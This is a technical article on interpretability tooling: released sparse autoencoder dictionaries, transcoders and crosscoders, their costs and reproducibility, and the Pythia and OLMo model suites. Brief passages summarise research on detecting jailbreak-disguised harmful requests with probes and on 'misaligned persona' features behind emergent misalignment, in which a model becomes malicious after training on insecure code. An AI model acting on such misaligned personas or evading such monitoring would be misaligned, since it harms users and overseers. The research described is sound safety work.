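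Most interpretability groups cannot afford to train dictionaries for every layer of a model. Since 2024, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and others have published their own dictionaries for anyone to download.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let *x* be an activation with *n* entries. An SAE turns it into a list *f*(*x*) of *M* numbers, one per latent, and then rebuilds *x* from that list:

$$f(x)=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}$$

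The first formula is the encoder and the second is the decoder. *M* is much larger than *n*. Each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is the direction of one latent, and the decoder adds up these directions, each multiplied by how active its latent is. The function σ decides which latents are active at all. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, used a function called JumpReLU, which gives each latent *i* its own learned threshold θ<sub>i</sub>:

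$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}(z_i)=\begin{cases}z_i & \text{if } z_i>\theta_i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 0.5, JumpReLU turns the scores 0.3, 2 and −1 into 0, 2 and 0. The older ReLU function sets only negative scores to zero, so it would keep the 0.3. Another common design, TopK, keeps the *k* highest scores for every token, whereas JumpReLU lets the number of active latents vary between tokens.

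Training minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\,\lVert f(x)\rVert_0$$

The first term is the squared error of the copy, and the second is the number of active latents multiplied by λ. Raising λ makes the copy use fewer latents but also makes it less accurate. The number of active latents changes in jumps as a threshold moves, so training has to use a smoothed estimate of its slope. No value of λ is the correct one, so Lieberum and colleagues published several dictionaries for each place in the model, with different average numbers of active latents.

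The training loss does not measure whether a latent matches a concept that people would recognise. Researchers usually check this after training by having a language model describe the texts that activate a latent, then testing whether the description predicts which other texts activate it.

An SAE describes a model's state at one place, but not how a layer changes that state. A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder structure but is trained to predict an MLP's output from its input. If a researcher holds the attention weights fixed, the direct effect of a latent in one transcoder on a latent in a later one is linear, which makes it much easier to trace a circuit from latent to latent. A skip transcoder adds a term *W*<sub>skip</sub>*x* to the output, where *x* is the MLP's input, so that a matrix computes the linear part of the MLP's output and the latents account for the rest. McDougall,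 Conmy and colleagues (2025) found in *Gemma Scope 2* that this term made reconstructions more accurate for a given number of active latents.

### The size of a full set

In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, each residual stream vector has 2,304 entries. The smallest dictionary that Lieberum and colleagues trained for every layer has 16,384 latents. The encoder and the decoder each need one number for every pair of entry and latent:

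$$2\times 2{,}304\times 16{,}384\approx 75\text{ million parameters}$$

The biases and thresholds add only about 35,000 parameters. A dictionary of this size has about as many parameters as the smallest Pythia model, and a university group can train one. But a full set covers three places in each of 26 layers: the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output. If all three are about equally wide, that makes 78 dictionaries with 5.9 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the model itself. Training each dictionary at about five sparsity levels brings the total to about 30 billion.

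The number of parameters grows quickly with larger models and wider dictionaries. Vectors in Gemma 2 9B have 3,584 entries, and a dictionary of 131,072 latents for one place has about 940 million parameters. Covering three places in each of the 42 layers takes 118 billion parameters at a single sparsity level.

The training data takes up even more space because SAEs are trained on activations rather than text. Storing the activations from one place in the 9-billion-parameter model for 8 billion tokens takes about 115 terabytes, at four bytes per number. Lieberum and colleagues kept these activations on disk because they calculated that rerunning the model for each new SAE would cost at least ten times as much. Training one SAE at full speed also required reading more than a gibibyte per second from disk.

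### Gemma Scope and its successor

Google DeepMind (2024) announced Gemma Scope on 31 July 2024. Until then, most SAE work outside the large companies had used small models, and work on larger models had mostly covered a single layer. Gemma Scope covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, three layers of the 27B model, and three layers of the chat version of the 9B model. It also includes transcoders for the 2B model. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting the different sparsity levels, with more than 30 million latents. Each SAE was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The project used about 20 pebibytes of storage and over 20% of GPT-3's training compute.

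Gemma Scope 2 followed on 19 December 2025. It covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions, with SAEs and transcoders at every layer. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that the project stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as the first release, and trained over a trillion parameters. Every layer has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 262,000 latents. Four layers in each model, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of its depth, have a wider range of sizes and sparsity levels, including residual stream dictionaries with about a million latents.

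The new dictionaries also use Matryoshka training, named after the Russian nesting dolls. The loss trains the first few thousand latents to reconstruct the model's activations reasonably well by themselves, then does the same for a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the whole dictionary. This reduces a fault called absorption. For example, an ordinary SAE may have one latent for words that start with L and another for "lion", but only the second is active on "lion" because activating both would increase the sparsity penalty. Someone studying the first latent would then see an unexplained gap. In a Matryoshka SAE, the early latents have to reconstruct the activations without the specialised ones, which favours general concepts.

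Some concepts are spread over several layers, and separate dictionaries for each layer can split them up. Gemma Scope 2 therefore includes crosscoders for the four chosen layers of every model. Each crosscoder latent reads from one layer and helps to reconstruct that layer and the later ones. The two smallest models also have cross-layer transcoders, which do the same for the outputs of all the MLPs. The number of parameters in a cross-layer transcoder grows with the square of the number of layers, which helps to explain why the larger models don't have them.

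McDougall and colleagues made each chat dictionary by further training the corresponding base dictionary on conversations. Latents with the same number therefore start out as the same direction in both dictionaries, so a researcher can compare them directly. Latent numbers don't normally correspond across dictionaries.

### Dictionaries for other families

*Llama Scope* (2024) provided 256 SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, three months after Gemma Scope. The interpretability company Goodfire released SAEs for the same model and for Llama 3.3 70B. The 70B SAE covers only layer 50, so researchers can't use it to find where in the model a concept first appears.

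Qwen models got their first broad set of dictionaries in May 2026, when Alibaba's Qwen Team published *Qwen-Scope*. It includes 544 residual-stream dictionaries for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, two of which are mixture-of-experts models. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues, another group at Alibaba, trained dictionaries for chat versions of Qwen3 and planned to release the weights within months.

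| Release | Models | Base or chat | Places covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B, 9B, part of 27B | Mostly base | Residual stream, attention and MLP |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Both | The same three, plus transcoders |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Base | Every layer and sublayer |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven models, 1.7B to 35B | Base, except one | Residual stream |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B, part of 8B | Chat | Residual stream, attention and MLP |

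Individual researchers have filled many of the gaps. By late 2026, the website Neuronpedia listed SAEs by David Chanin for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3 7B, by Bartosz Cywinski for Olmo 3 32B, and by Andy Arditi for OpenAI's gpt-oss. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, the work of one person, covers all 64 layers of a 27-billion-parameter model but was trained only on programming text. Each final dictionary was trained on 110 million tokens, compared with at least 4 billion for each dictionary in Gemma Scope. A single researcher can therefore now cover every layer of a fairly large model by accepting a narrow subject and much less training. For comparison, He and colleagues trained their set on 14 graphics processors. So far, only companies have produced anything as broad as Gemma Scope 2.

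SAELens, a software library by Bloom, Tigges and colleagues (2024), loads these dictionaries and also trains new ones. A researcher gives the name of a release and of one dictionary in it, for example:

`SAE.from_pretrained(release="gemma-scope-2-4b-it-resid_post", sae_id="layer_17_width_16k_l0_small")`

SAELens provides a common format for SAEs, much as TransformerLens provides a common interface for models. Different groups save their SAEs in this format, so the same analysis code can run on SAEs from Google and from a single volunteer.

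Neuronpedia, a website created by the engineer Johnny Lin, lets researchers study latents without running anything locally. For each latent, the site shows the texts that activate it most, the output tokens it promotes, how often it is active, and usually a machine-written description. Visitors can search the descriptions, enter a sentence to see which latents it activates, or strengthen a latent and see how the output changes. Neuronpedia has more than 64 million Gemma Scope 2 latents, according to *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026). The site also runs Llama 3.3 70B, as Neuronpedia reported in *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, so researchers can test that model's latents without owning the hardware to run it.

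### Which checks became cheap

Suppose a researcher finds a latent in Gemma 3 4B that is active on fraudulent emails and wants to know whether other models have one. Dictionaries already exist for the other four Gemma 3 sizes, with the same design, the same kind of training text, and matching relative depths and sparsity levels. The researcher can run the same emails through each model and look for latents that are active on them and on little else. Comparing models this way, or following the concept from layer to layer, now takes a day's work instead of a training project that few groups could have afforded.

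Findings are harder to check in Qwen. Qwen-Scope has no SAEs for attention or MLP outputs, so it can't be used to check findings about either. Its SAEs use TopK with 50 or 100 active latents and were trained on text from the company's own training data. If the researcher finds a clean fraud latent in Gemma and only a vague one in Qwen, the cause could be a difference in the models, the SAE designs or the text used to train the SAEs.

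Even a chat model and its base model may need separate dictionaries. McDougall and colleagues report that dictionaries usually carry over from one to the other with little change. But an individual's model card, *SAEs for google/gemma-4-E4B-it (layers 7 / 21 / 35)*, describes a case in Gemma 4 where they did not. It reports variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation. On the chat model, the base dictionaries scored between −69 and −1,008. Further training on the chat model's activations raised the scores to between 0.81 and 0.87. A few enormous activation values, rather than a change in the model's concepts, may have caused the low scores, but anyone who skipped this test would have been using dictionaries that badly misrepresented the chat model's activations.

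Researchers may also find that no one has released an SAE for the model they need to check. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* used SAEs on GPT-4o to study why training a model on insecure code makes it malicious on unrelated topics. It found "misaligned persona" latents, including one for a toxic character. In *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025), Andy Arditi and a colleague looked for similar latents in the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B and described examples in both. They also released their SAEs for the two models, so other researchers can study those models without training their own.

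In all these cases the researcher still has to decide which latent in one dictionary corresponds to which in another, because the order of latents is arbitrary, like the order of heads in a layer. Machine-written descriptions help with the search but are weak evidence of a match, because an SAE's latents can get convincing descriptions even when the SAE was trained on a model with random weights. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this with GPT-2. If two dictionaries were trained on activations from the same place in one model, a researcher can compare the latents' directions. Two models of different widths don't share a space of directions, so researchers have to compare the texts that activate the latents instead.

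### Changing only the seed

Two SAEs trained on the same model can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the sixth-layer MLP of Pythia 160M. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the random seed used to initialize their parameters.

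To compare them, Paulo and Belrose paired each latent in the first dictionary with a different one in the second. If *d*<sub>i</sub> and *d′*<sub>j</sub> are the latents' directions, the best pairing π maximises the average similarity:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\cos\left(d_i,\;d'_{\pi(i)}\right)$$

The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They paired encoder directions and decoder directions separately. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine of at least 0.7.

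Only 42% of latents were shared, and in an SAE with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were. Even among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unshared latents had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other SAE was active on short fragments inside longer words.

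This gives cross-model checks a baseline that they often lack. If 70% of the latents in a Llama dictionary have no match in a second dictionary for the same model, then failing to find a Gemma latent in Llama is weak evidence about Llama. A useful comparison would measure how much more often latents match between two seeds than between two models.

The same result casts doubt on some apparent agreement between SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's team that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope started from the same seed. They argue that this probably helped another group match latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. Gemma Scope 2 includes extra seeds for one combination of width and sparsity at the four chosen layers, so its users can check whether a latent reappears with a different seed. Each extra seed takes as much compute to train as the first, which is presumably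 why there aren't more.

Gerasimov and colleagues found more overlap between training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on layer 7 of GPT-2, and on average a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. Their test was easier to pass than Paulo and Belrose's because it compared only decoder directions and allowed several latents to share a match, but this probably explains little of the gap. Paulo and Belrose got almost the same fraction of shared latents when they dropped their one-to-one rule. They also found less overlap in larger dictionaries, and their dictionaries had two to eight times as many latents as those of Gerasimov and colleagues.

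The design of the SAE matters too. These are the figures of Gerasimov and colleagues for GPT-2 with about 60 latents active per token. "Stable" latents reappear in at least 95% of runs and "unstable" ones in at most 5%:

| SAE design | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Based on these numbers, the JumpReLU dictionaries in Gemma Scope should be somewhat more repeatable than the TopK ones in Qwen-Scope, but the percentages come from one layer of GPT-2 and may not apply to either. Longer training helps only up to a point, since the unstable share of the TopK dictionaries levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

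Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing unstable latents did much less damage to the SAE's reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing stable ones. They removed four times as many unstable latents to compensate for their being active less often. Unstable latents more often responded to word fragments or punctuation, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and broader meanings.

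The unstable latents aren't random either, because those from one run together span nearly the same region of activation space as those from another. Different pairs of directions, such as north and east or north-east and south-east, can describe every point on a map equally well. Similarly, different sets of latents may describe such a region equally well, and which set an SAE learns may depend on the seed. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. They don't claim that this explains every unstable latent in a real model.

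This suggests starting a cross-model check with latents that reappear across seeds, and comparing groups of related latents where single ones don't match.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

A latent that reappears in every run may still have little practical use. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They compared SAEs with a linear probe, which learns from labelled examples a weighted sum of an activation's entries that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. They tested both methods on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using about 3,850 prompts from datasets other than the training ones, with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training.

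The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. No single SAE latent could separate even the training examples. A combination of about 20 latents did well on prompts like those in training but clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations also did worse than one trained on the originals, so the SAE was probably discarding relevant information.

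SAEs did help in one way, by exposing accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as prompts ending in brackets. The team removed these differences before the comparison. Smith and colleagues note that this slightly favoured the linear probes, which might otherwise have learned them. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could spot such problems about as well. The two studies share some authors, so they are not fully independent, though Smith and colleagues also cite negative results from other groups on steering models and on removing knowledge from them.

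The team concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability soon and that the field had probably invested too much in them. It made basic research on SAEs a lower priority. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that results from one task in one model wouldn't justify that decision alone. They were more worried by how few cases anyone had found where SAEs clearly outperformed simpler methods.

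Nine months later the same Google DeepMind team published Gemma Scope 2. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team repeats that it has deprioritised basic SAE research but hopes the release will still be useful to others. McDougall and colleagues add that good outside work with the first Gemma Scope had encouraged them. They are more interested in tracing large circuits and finding out why a model behaves strangely than in new SAE designs. Releasing SAEs is consistent with deprioritising basic research on them, because Smith and colleagues had expected SAEs to remain useful for exploring unexplained behaviour, and most of the cost of an SAE comes before anyone can use it, so one company can pay it for everybody.

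In the results on harmful requests, the dictionary had no single latent for harmful intent, yet a linear probe found the information in the same activations. A missing latent in a second model's dictionary is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the concept. When researchers know which concept they are looking for and have labelled examples, they can train a probe on any open-weight model with a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train a dictionary. Dictionaries are more useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to label.

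## Experiments within one model suite

Models from different families differ in training text, tokenizer and design. A model suite keeps most of these fixed and varies one known factor, such as size or random seed, so there are few possible explanations when two of its models give different results. Pythia, a suite from the open research group EleutherAI, has been the usual choice for such experiments since 2023.

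### How Pythia is built

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) describe models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed. They trained all eight models in each set on the same text in the same order. EleutherAI later added models with 14 and 31 million parameters.

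The developers saved each model before training (step 0), at ten early steps that double from 1 to 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000:

$$1+10+143=154\text{ checkpoints}$$

At each step a model reads 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, which converts steps into tokens as follows:

| Step | Tokens read | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 million | almost none |
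| 512 | 1.07 billion | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 0.7% |
| 2,000 | 4.2 billion | 1.4% |
| 10,000 | 21 billion | 7% |
| 143,000 | 300 billion | 100% |

There is no checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000, or between 1,000 and 2,000. Two models can therefore seem to form an attention head at the same step, 1,000, even if one formed it after 1.1 billion tokens and the other after 2 billion. Many of the changes that interpretability researchers care about happen during this part of training.

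Biderman and colleagues put consistency ahead of performance. For example, they ran attention and the MLP in parallel within each layer of every model, although developers usually avoid this in models below 6 billion parameters. The models still performed about as well as OPT models of the same size.

### Which comparisons are clean

At any given step, every model in a set has been trained on exactly the same text, so a researcher can compare the 160-million-parameter and 2.8-billion-parameter models at step 5,000 without a difference in training data affecting the result. Comparing two checkpoints of one model shows the effect of further training, and comparing models trained on the two versions of the Pile shows the effect of repeated text. The deduplicated version has only 207 billion tokens, so models trained on it begin a second pass at about step 99,000, and researchers can compare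 checkpoints from just before and just after.

EleutherAI also provides a tool that reconstructs the text a model was trained on at each step. Biderman and colleagues used it to rerun the last 7% or 21% of training with most pronouns changed to feminine ones. The models then scored lower on a targeted measure of gender bias. The altered pronouns are the obvious explanation because nothing else in the training changed.

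The effect of size is harder to isolate because the larger models also have different numbers of layers and heads and lower learning rates. The number of heads doesn't always rise with size. The 410-million-parameter model has 384 heads (24 layers of 16), while the 1-billion-parameter model has only 128 (16 layers of 8). A count of some type of head could therefore fall between these two models for reasons that have little to do with their capacity. The parameter counts in the models' names can also mislead, because they include the parameters that convert tokens into vectors and back. These make up most of the smallest model's 70 million parameters, leaving only 19 million in the layers between. Counting only the parameters in those layers, the largest model is about 600 times as big as the smallest, rather than 170 times.

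The training runs weren't entirely uniform either. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that the 1-billion run used a different 16-bit number format from the 1.4-billion run and restarted several times. It also reports a defect in the 1-billion model's checkpoints. An odd result in that model is worth rechecking before anyone attributes it to size.

### Adding random seeds

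The original suite has one training run for each size and dataset. If the 160-million-parameter model has a head that the 410-million-parameter model lacks, the difference could be due to size or to chance. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) makes it possible to tell these apart by adding nine training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, for a total of ten per size. The new runs come with about 7,000 checkpoints.

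A new seed changes both a model's starting parameters and the text in each batch. The training software shuffles documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so the seed affects where the text is cut as well as the order of the sequences. If two seeds produce different circuits, researchers can't tell which change caused the difference.

Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally similar across seeds, but the individual answers were not. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two models actually agree (*p<sub>o</sub>*) with how often they would agree by chance (*p<sub>e</sub>*):

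$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

On two sets of science questions, models of the same size ended training with a kappa of about 0.5. If chance agreement is 25%, two such models choose the same answer about 62% of the time. Similar scores are therefore weak evidence that two models work in the same way, even when only the seed differs.

The models' internal representations developed more uniformly. The researchers trained probes to read seven kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech and sentiment, from the activations. Probe accuracy began to rise at around step 1,000 and mostly levelled off by step 10,000. The accuracy curves for different model sizes had an average correlation of 0.99.

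Two of the fifty runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model, had sudden spikes in training loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues summarised each checkpoint by statistics of its parameters, such as their average size and variance, and fitted a statistical model that assigned every checkpoint to one of five states. Normal runs passed through the states in order, while these two fell back to an earlier state. They diverged from the normal runs well before their test scores dropped. However, the method needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final performance reliably, so it would save little computing.

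Only two of the fifty runs failed, but both were among the ten at the largest size. A researcher with only one run of that size might have used seed 3 and reported its peculiarities as an effect of scale. There are no public Pythia seeds above 410 million parameters, so they can't be used to test whether such runs become more common in larger models.

Researchers were still using these seeds in late 2026. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) compares pairs of models that differ only in seed, at five sizes and 29 points in training. It tests whether individual entries of the models' residual stream vectors match better than they would after a random rotation. If they do, individual entries could be worth comparing across models, even though nothing obvious in the architecture fixes their order.

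### Four circuits followed through training

Before the extra seeds came out, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) had used the original suite to follow circuits through training, in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They chose four simple tasks that others had already studied in other models:

| Task | Example | Preferred continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Name completion | "When Ada and Tom went out, Tom gave a book to" | "Ada" over "Tom" |
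| Gendered pronoun | "Paul is a good cook, isn't" | "he" over "she" |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" | 33–99 over 00–32 |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are" over "is" |

Each task has a numerical score. For names and pronouns it is the difference between two logits. For greater-than, it is the total probability of the valid years minus that of the invalid ones:

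$$\sum_{y=33}^{99}p(y)-\sum_{y=0}^{32}p(y)$$

To find a circuit, Tigges and colleagues paired each sentence with a corrupted version that pushes the model towards a different answer, for example by repeating Ada's name instead of Tom's. An edge carries one component's output to a later component. Patching in its value from the corrupted sentence shows how much the answer depends on that edge. Testing every edge separately at every checkpoint would have been too slow, so they used EAP-IG, which estimates all the effects together from gradients, the rates at which the score responds to small changes inside the model.

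They then looked for the smallest set of high-scoring edges that kept at least 80% of the model's score when every other edge carried corrupted activations. They measured task performance in models of up to 12 billion parameters, but had only enough computing power to search for circuits in models of up to 2.8 billion.

The attention heads involved appeared at similar points in training across model sizes. Induction heads appeared in most models soon after 2 billion tokens, which matches what Olsson and colleagues had found in other models. The heads that copy the correct name appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models improved at the name task. Models from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned this task soonest, but the two largest learned it only about as fast as the 160-million-parameter model.

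The procedure for completing names also stayed the same. Tigges and colleagues worked it out in the fully trained 160-million-parameter model, where it has broadly the same stages as in GPT-2, from detecting the repeated name to producing the answer. For each step, they measured how much of the influence on the next group of heads came from the expected source. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final group. Once the circuit had formed, they remained stable in every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The same steps therefore matter in the larger models, but there may be additional routes to the answer.

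The heads that carried out the steps did change. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 of layer 4 started copying names after about 4 billion tokens and stopped abruptly at 30 billion. Near the end of training, a head six layers later replaced the main successor head, which turns a number or weekday into the next one. Performance hardly changed. A list of the heads made at step 10,000 would be partly wrong for the same model at step 143,000, but a description of the procedure would still be correct.

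Circuits also tended to have more components in larger models. The correlation between circuit size and model size ranged from 0.6 for the pronoun task to 0.9 for the greater-than task. Only a few models were compared, so the 0.6 correlation is weak evidence of a trend. Larger models also usually have more components to begin with.

Even the stable procedure differs in detail from the one that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the probability of words already in the text, work against the correct name in GPT-2 but help in Pythia, where they mostly suppress the wrong name. The 160-million-parameter Pythia model also lacks the duplicate-token heads that the other sizes use. Whether the circuit "generalises" therefore depends on whether the term refers to the overall procedure or to every part and its role.

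### When the output lags behind the model

The shared onset at around 2 billion tokens has another possible explanation. Researchers often date a skill by when the model first prefers the right token, and that preference depends on the unembedding, which is itself still learning early in training. If *h* is the final vector and *w* is the unembedding matrix's row for one token, the token's logit is *h*·*w*, and its change between two checkpoints has three parts:

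$$\Delta(h\cdot w)=\Delta h\cdot w+h\cdot\Delta w+\Delta h\cdot\Delta w$$

The logit alone can't show whether the model has learned something new (Δ*h*) or has only become able to express what it had already learned (Δ*w*). In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) give an example from the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model at step 1,000. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model gives "is" a higher logit than "are". When they decoded the same hidden vector with the unembedding from the end of training, "are" had the higher logit.

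They found that Pythia's unembedding reorganises between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, or roughly 1.2 to 3.3 billion tokens. Induction heads appear in the same window. By then, linear probes could already detect grammatical number in vectors that still led the model to produce the wrong verb. The researchers also trained small models that differed only in how fast the unembedding learned. Faster learning sooner closed the gap between what the probes could detect and what the model produced.

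He, Shen and colleagues include Tigges and colleagues' head scores among the measurements with this ambiguity, since some of the scores pass through the unembedding. The order of events in the circuits could still be right. But if the unembedding develops on a similar schedule in all Pythia models, that shared schedule could make skills seem to start together even when the models learned them at different times.

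### Previous-token heads in 36 models

Measuring where heads attend avoids this problem, because attention weights don't pass through the unembedding. Trott did this for previous-token heads in nine seeds at each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), 36 models in all. He gave each model sentences from ten English stories and calculated every head's average attention to the preceding token, the score *R<sub>h</sub>* defined earlier. He then followed the highest score in the model at each training step *t*:

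$$M(t)=\max_h R_h(t)$$

In nearly all the models, *M* rose sharply around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on training step explained 95% of the variation across all sizes and seeds. Trott also correlated the curves of every pair of models, and the correlation averaged 0.99 for two seeds of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes.

These correlations are a weaker test of similarity than they look. Most of the 16 checkpoints he used come from the first 1,000 steps, so each curve is mostly a long low stretch followed by a jump. Any two models that jump between the same pair of checkpoints will have a high correlation, however much they differ otherwise. The result is strong evidence that the heads appear at about the same time, but weaker evidence about the finer details of their development.

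Size still had an effect. In larger models, attention to the previous token tended to rise slightly earlier and more steeply, and it peaked higher. The correlation between two models of different sizes was also higher when both were larger. This fits the idea that better models converge on similar solutions, but four sizes, all below half a billion parameters, are limited evidence for it.

The heads' positions were much less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest previous-token head was in layer 3 for some seeds and in layer 4 for others. Across model sizes, attention to the previous token showed some sign of peaking in the middle layers and was lower in late ones. The findings about position also changed when Trott compared a head's attention to the previous token with its attention to the current token, but the findings about timing stayed the same.

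Trott measured only attention and did not test what the heads do. He chose the simplest head and the most closely related models because he reasoned that generalisation should at least succeed there, and it did for timing. If position varies this much between seeds, a claim such as "these heads sit in layer 3" needs to be checked on more than one seed, even for the model it describes.

### Heads that separate word senses

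In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) used ambiguous nouns to study what such heads do. For example, "lamb" means meat in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". They used 504 pairs of sentences for which people had rated how related the two uses of a word were. They measured the distance between the model's two vectors for the word in each pair, then calculated how much of the variation in human ratings these distances explained.

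The share was 15% in the 14-million-parameter model, 52% in the 410-million model and 60% in the 6.9-billion model, which did best. Human raters would reach 64% by the same measure. Performance jumped at around training steps 1,000 and 2,000. At about the same time, some attention heads began to attend from the noun to the word that settles its meaning.

In the dataset, the word that settles the noun's meaning always comes directly before the noun, so a head that simply attends to the previous token would look like one that tracks word meaning. Rivière and Trott therefore inserted words between the two, as in "friendly sort of lamb". Of the two best candidate heads in the 14-million-parameter model, one still attended to "friendly", but the other switched to "of". Neither performed well when a verb settled the meaning instead, as in "polished the case" and "filed the case". Several heads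 in the 410-million-parameter model passed both tests.

They then disabled the candidate heads by zeroing the parameters that direct their attention, and compared the loss in score with the loss from disabling other heads in the same layers. In the 14-million-parameter model, disabling the candidates removed about 21 percentage points more of its original score. In the 410-million-parameter model, the difference was less than one point on average and disappeared in the best-performing layer. The larger model has 16 times as many heads, and others may perform the same function as the candidates.

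Removing the heads that looked most like general specialists in word meaning had the least effect. A researcher who used only ablation to check whether the 14-million-parameter model's result holds in the larger model could easily conclude that the larger model has no such heads, while looking only at attention could lead them to conclude that these heads are important.

Rivière and Trott repeated the attention analysis, but not the ablations, on nine seeds of the 14-million-parameter model. The timing was again very similar. The strongest head was in layer 3 in about half of the seeds and in layer 4 in the others. *PolyPythias* varied both the sequence of text and the starting parameters across seeds, so either could explain the difference in layer, although Rivière and Trott describe the sequence as the same for every seed.

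### What one suite cannot show

All Pythia models share a tokenizer, an architecture and a body of English training text, the Pile. If heads appear after 2 billion tokens in all of them, the reason could be something general about transformers or something particular to the Pile. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which. They suggest that models learn the most frequently useful skills first. With the same training text, heads would then appear at the same time across Pythia models, but not necessarily in other models. Testing more sizes or seeds from the same suite can't distinguish between the two explanations.

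The tasks also have to be easy enough for small models, and even so, the smallest can't do them all. The 70-million-parameter model never learns to complete names. Models may be able to solve harder tasks in more than one way, and larger models might differ in which way they use. Pythia models are also base models, trained only to continue text, so researchers can't use them to study directly the further training that turns a base model into a chatbot, or the long written reasoning of recent models. Even the largest, with 12 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, is small and briefly trained by 2026 standards.

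### Newer suites with open checkpoints

The Allen Institute for AI has done the most to fill these gaps with its OLMo models. OLMo 2 comes in four sizes, from 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, about 20 times as many as Pythia. Ettinger and colleagues released the data, the code and all the intermediate checkpoints. They also name three other developers of fully open models, Marin, Apertus and LLM360. The last two offer models with 70 billion parameters.

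OLMo also includes checkpoints from after base training. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists separate public checkpoints for the base model, the model after training on example answers, the model after training on preferences between answers, and the finished chat model. These exist for all four sizes of OLMo 2 and both sizes of Olmo 3. A researcher can therefore take a circuit from the base model and see at which stage, if any, it changes. Olmo 3 also includes versions trained to write out their reasoning, and others trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

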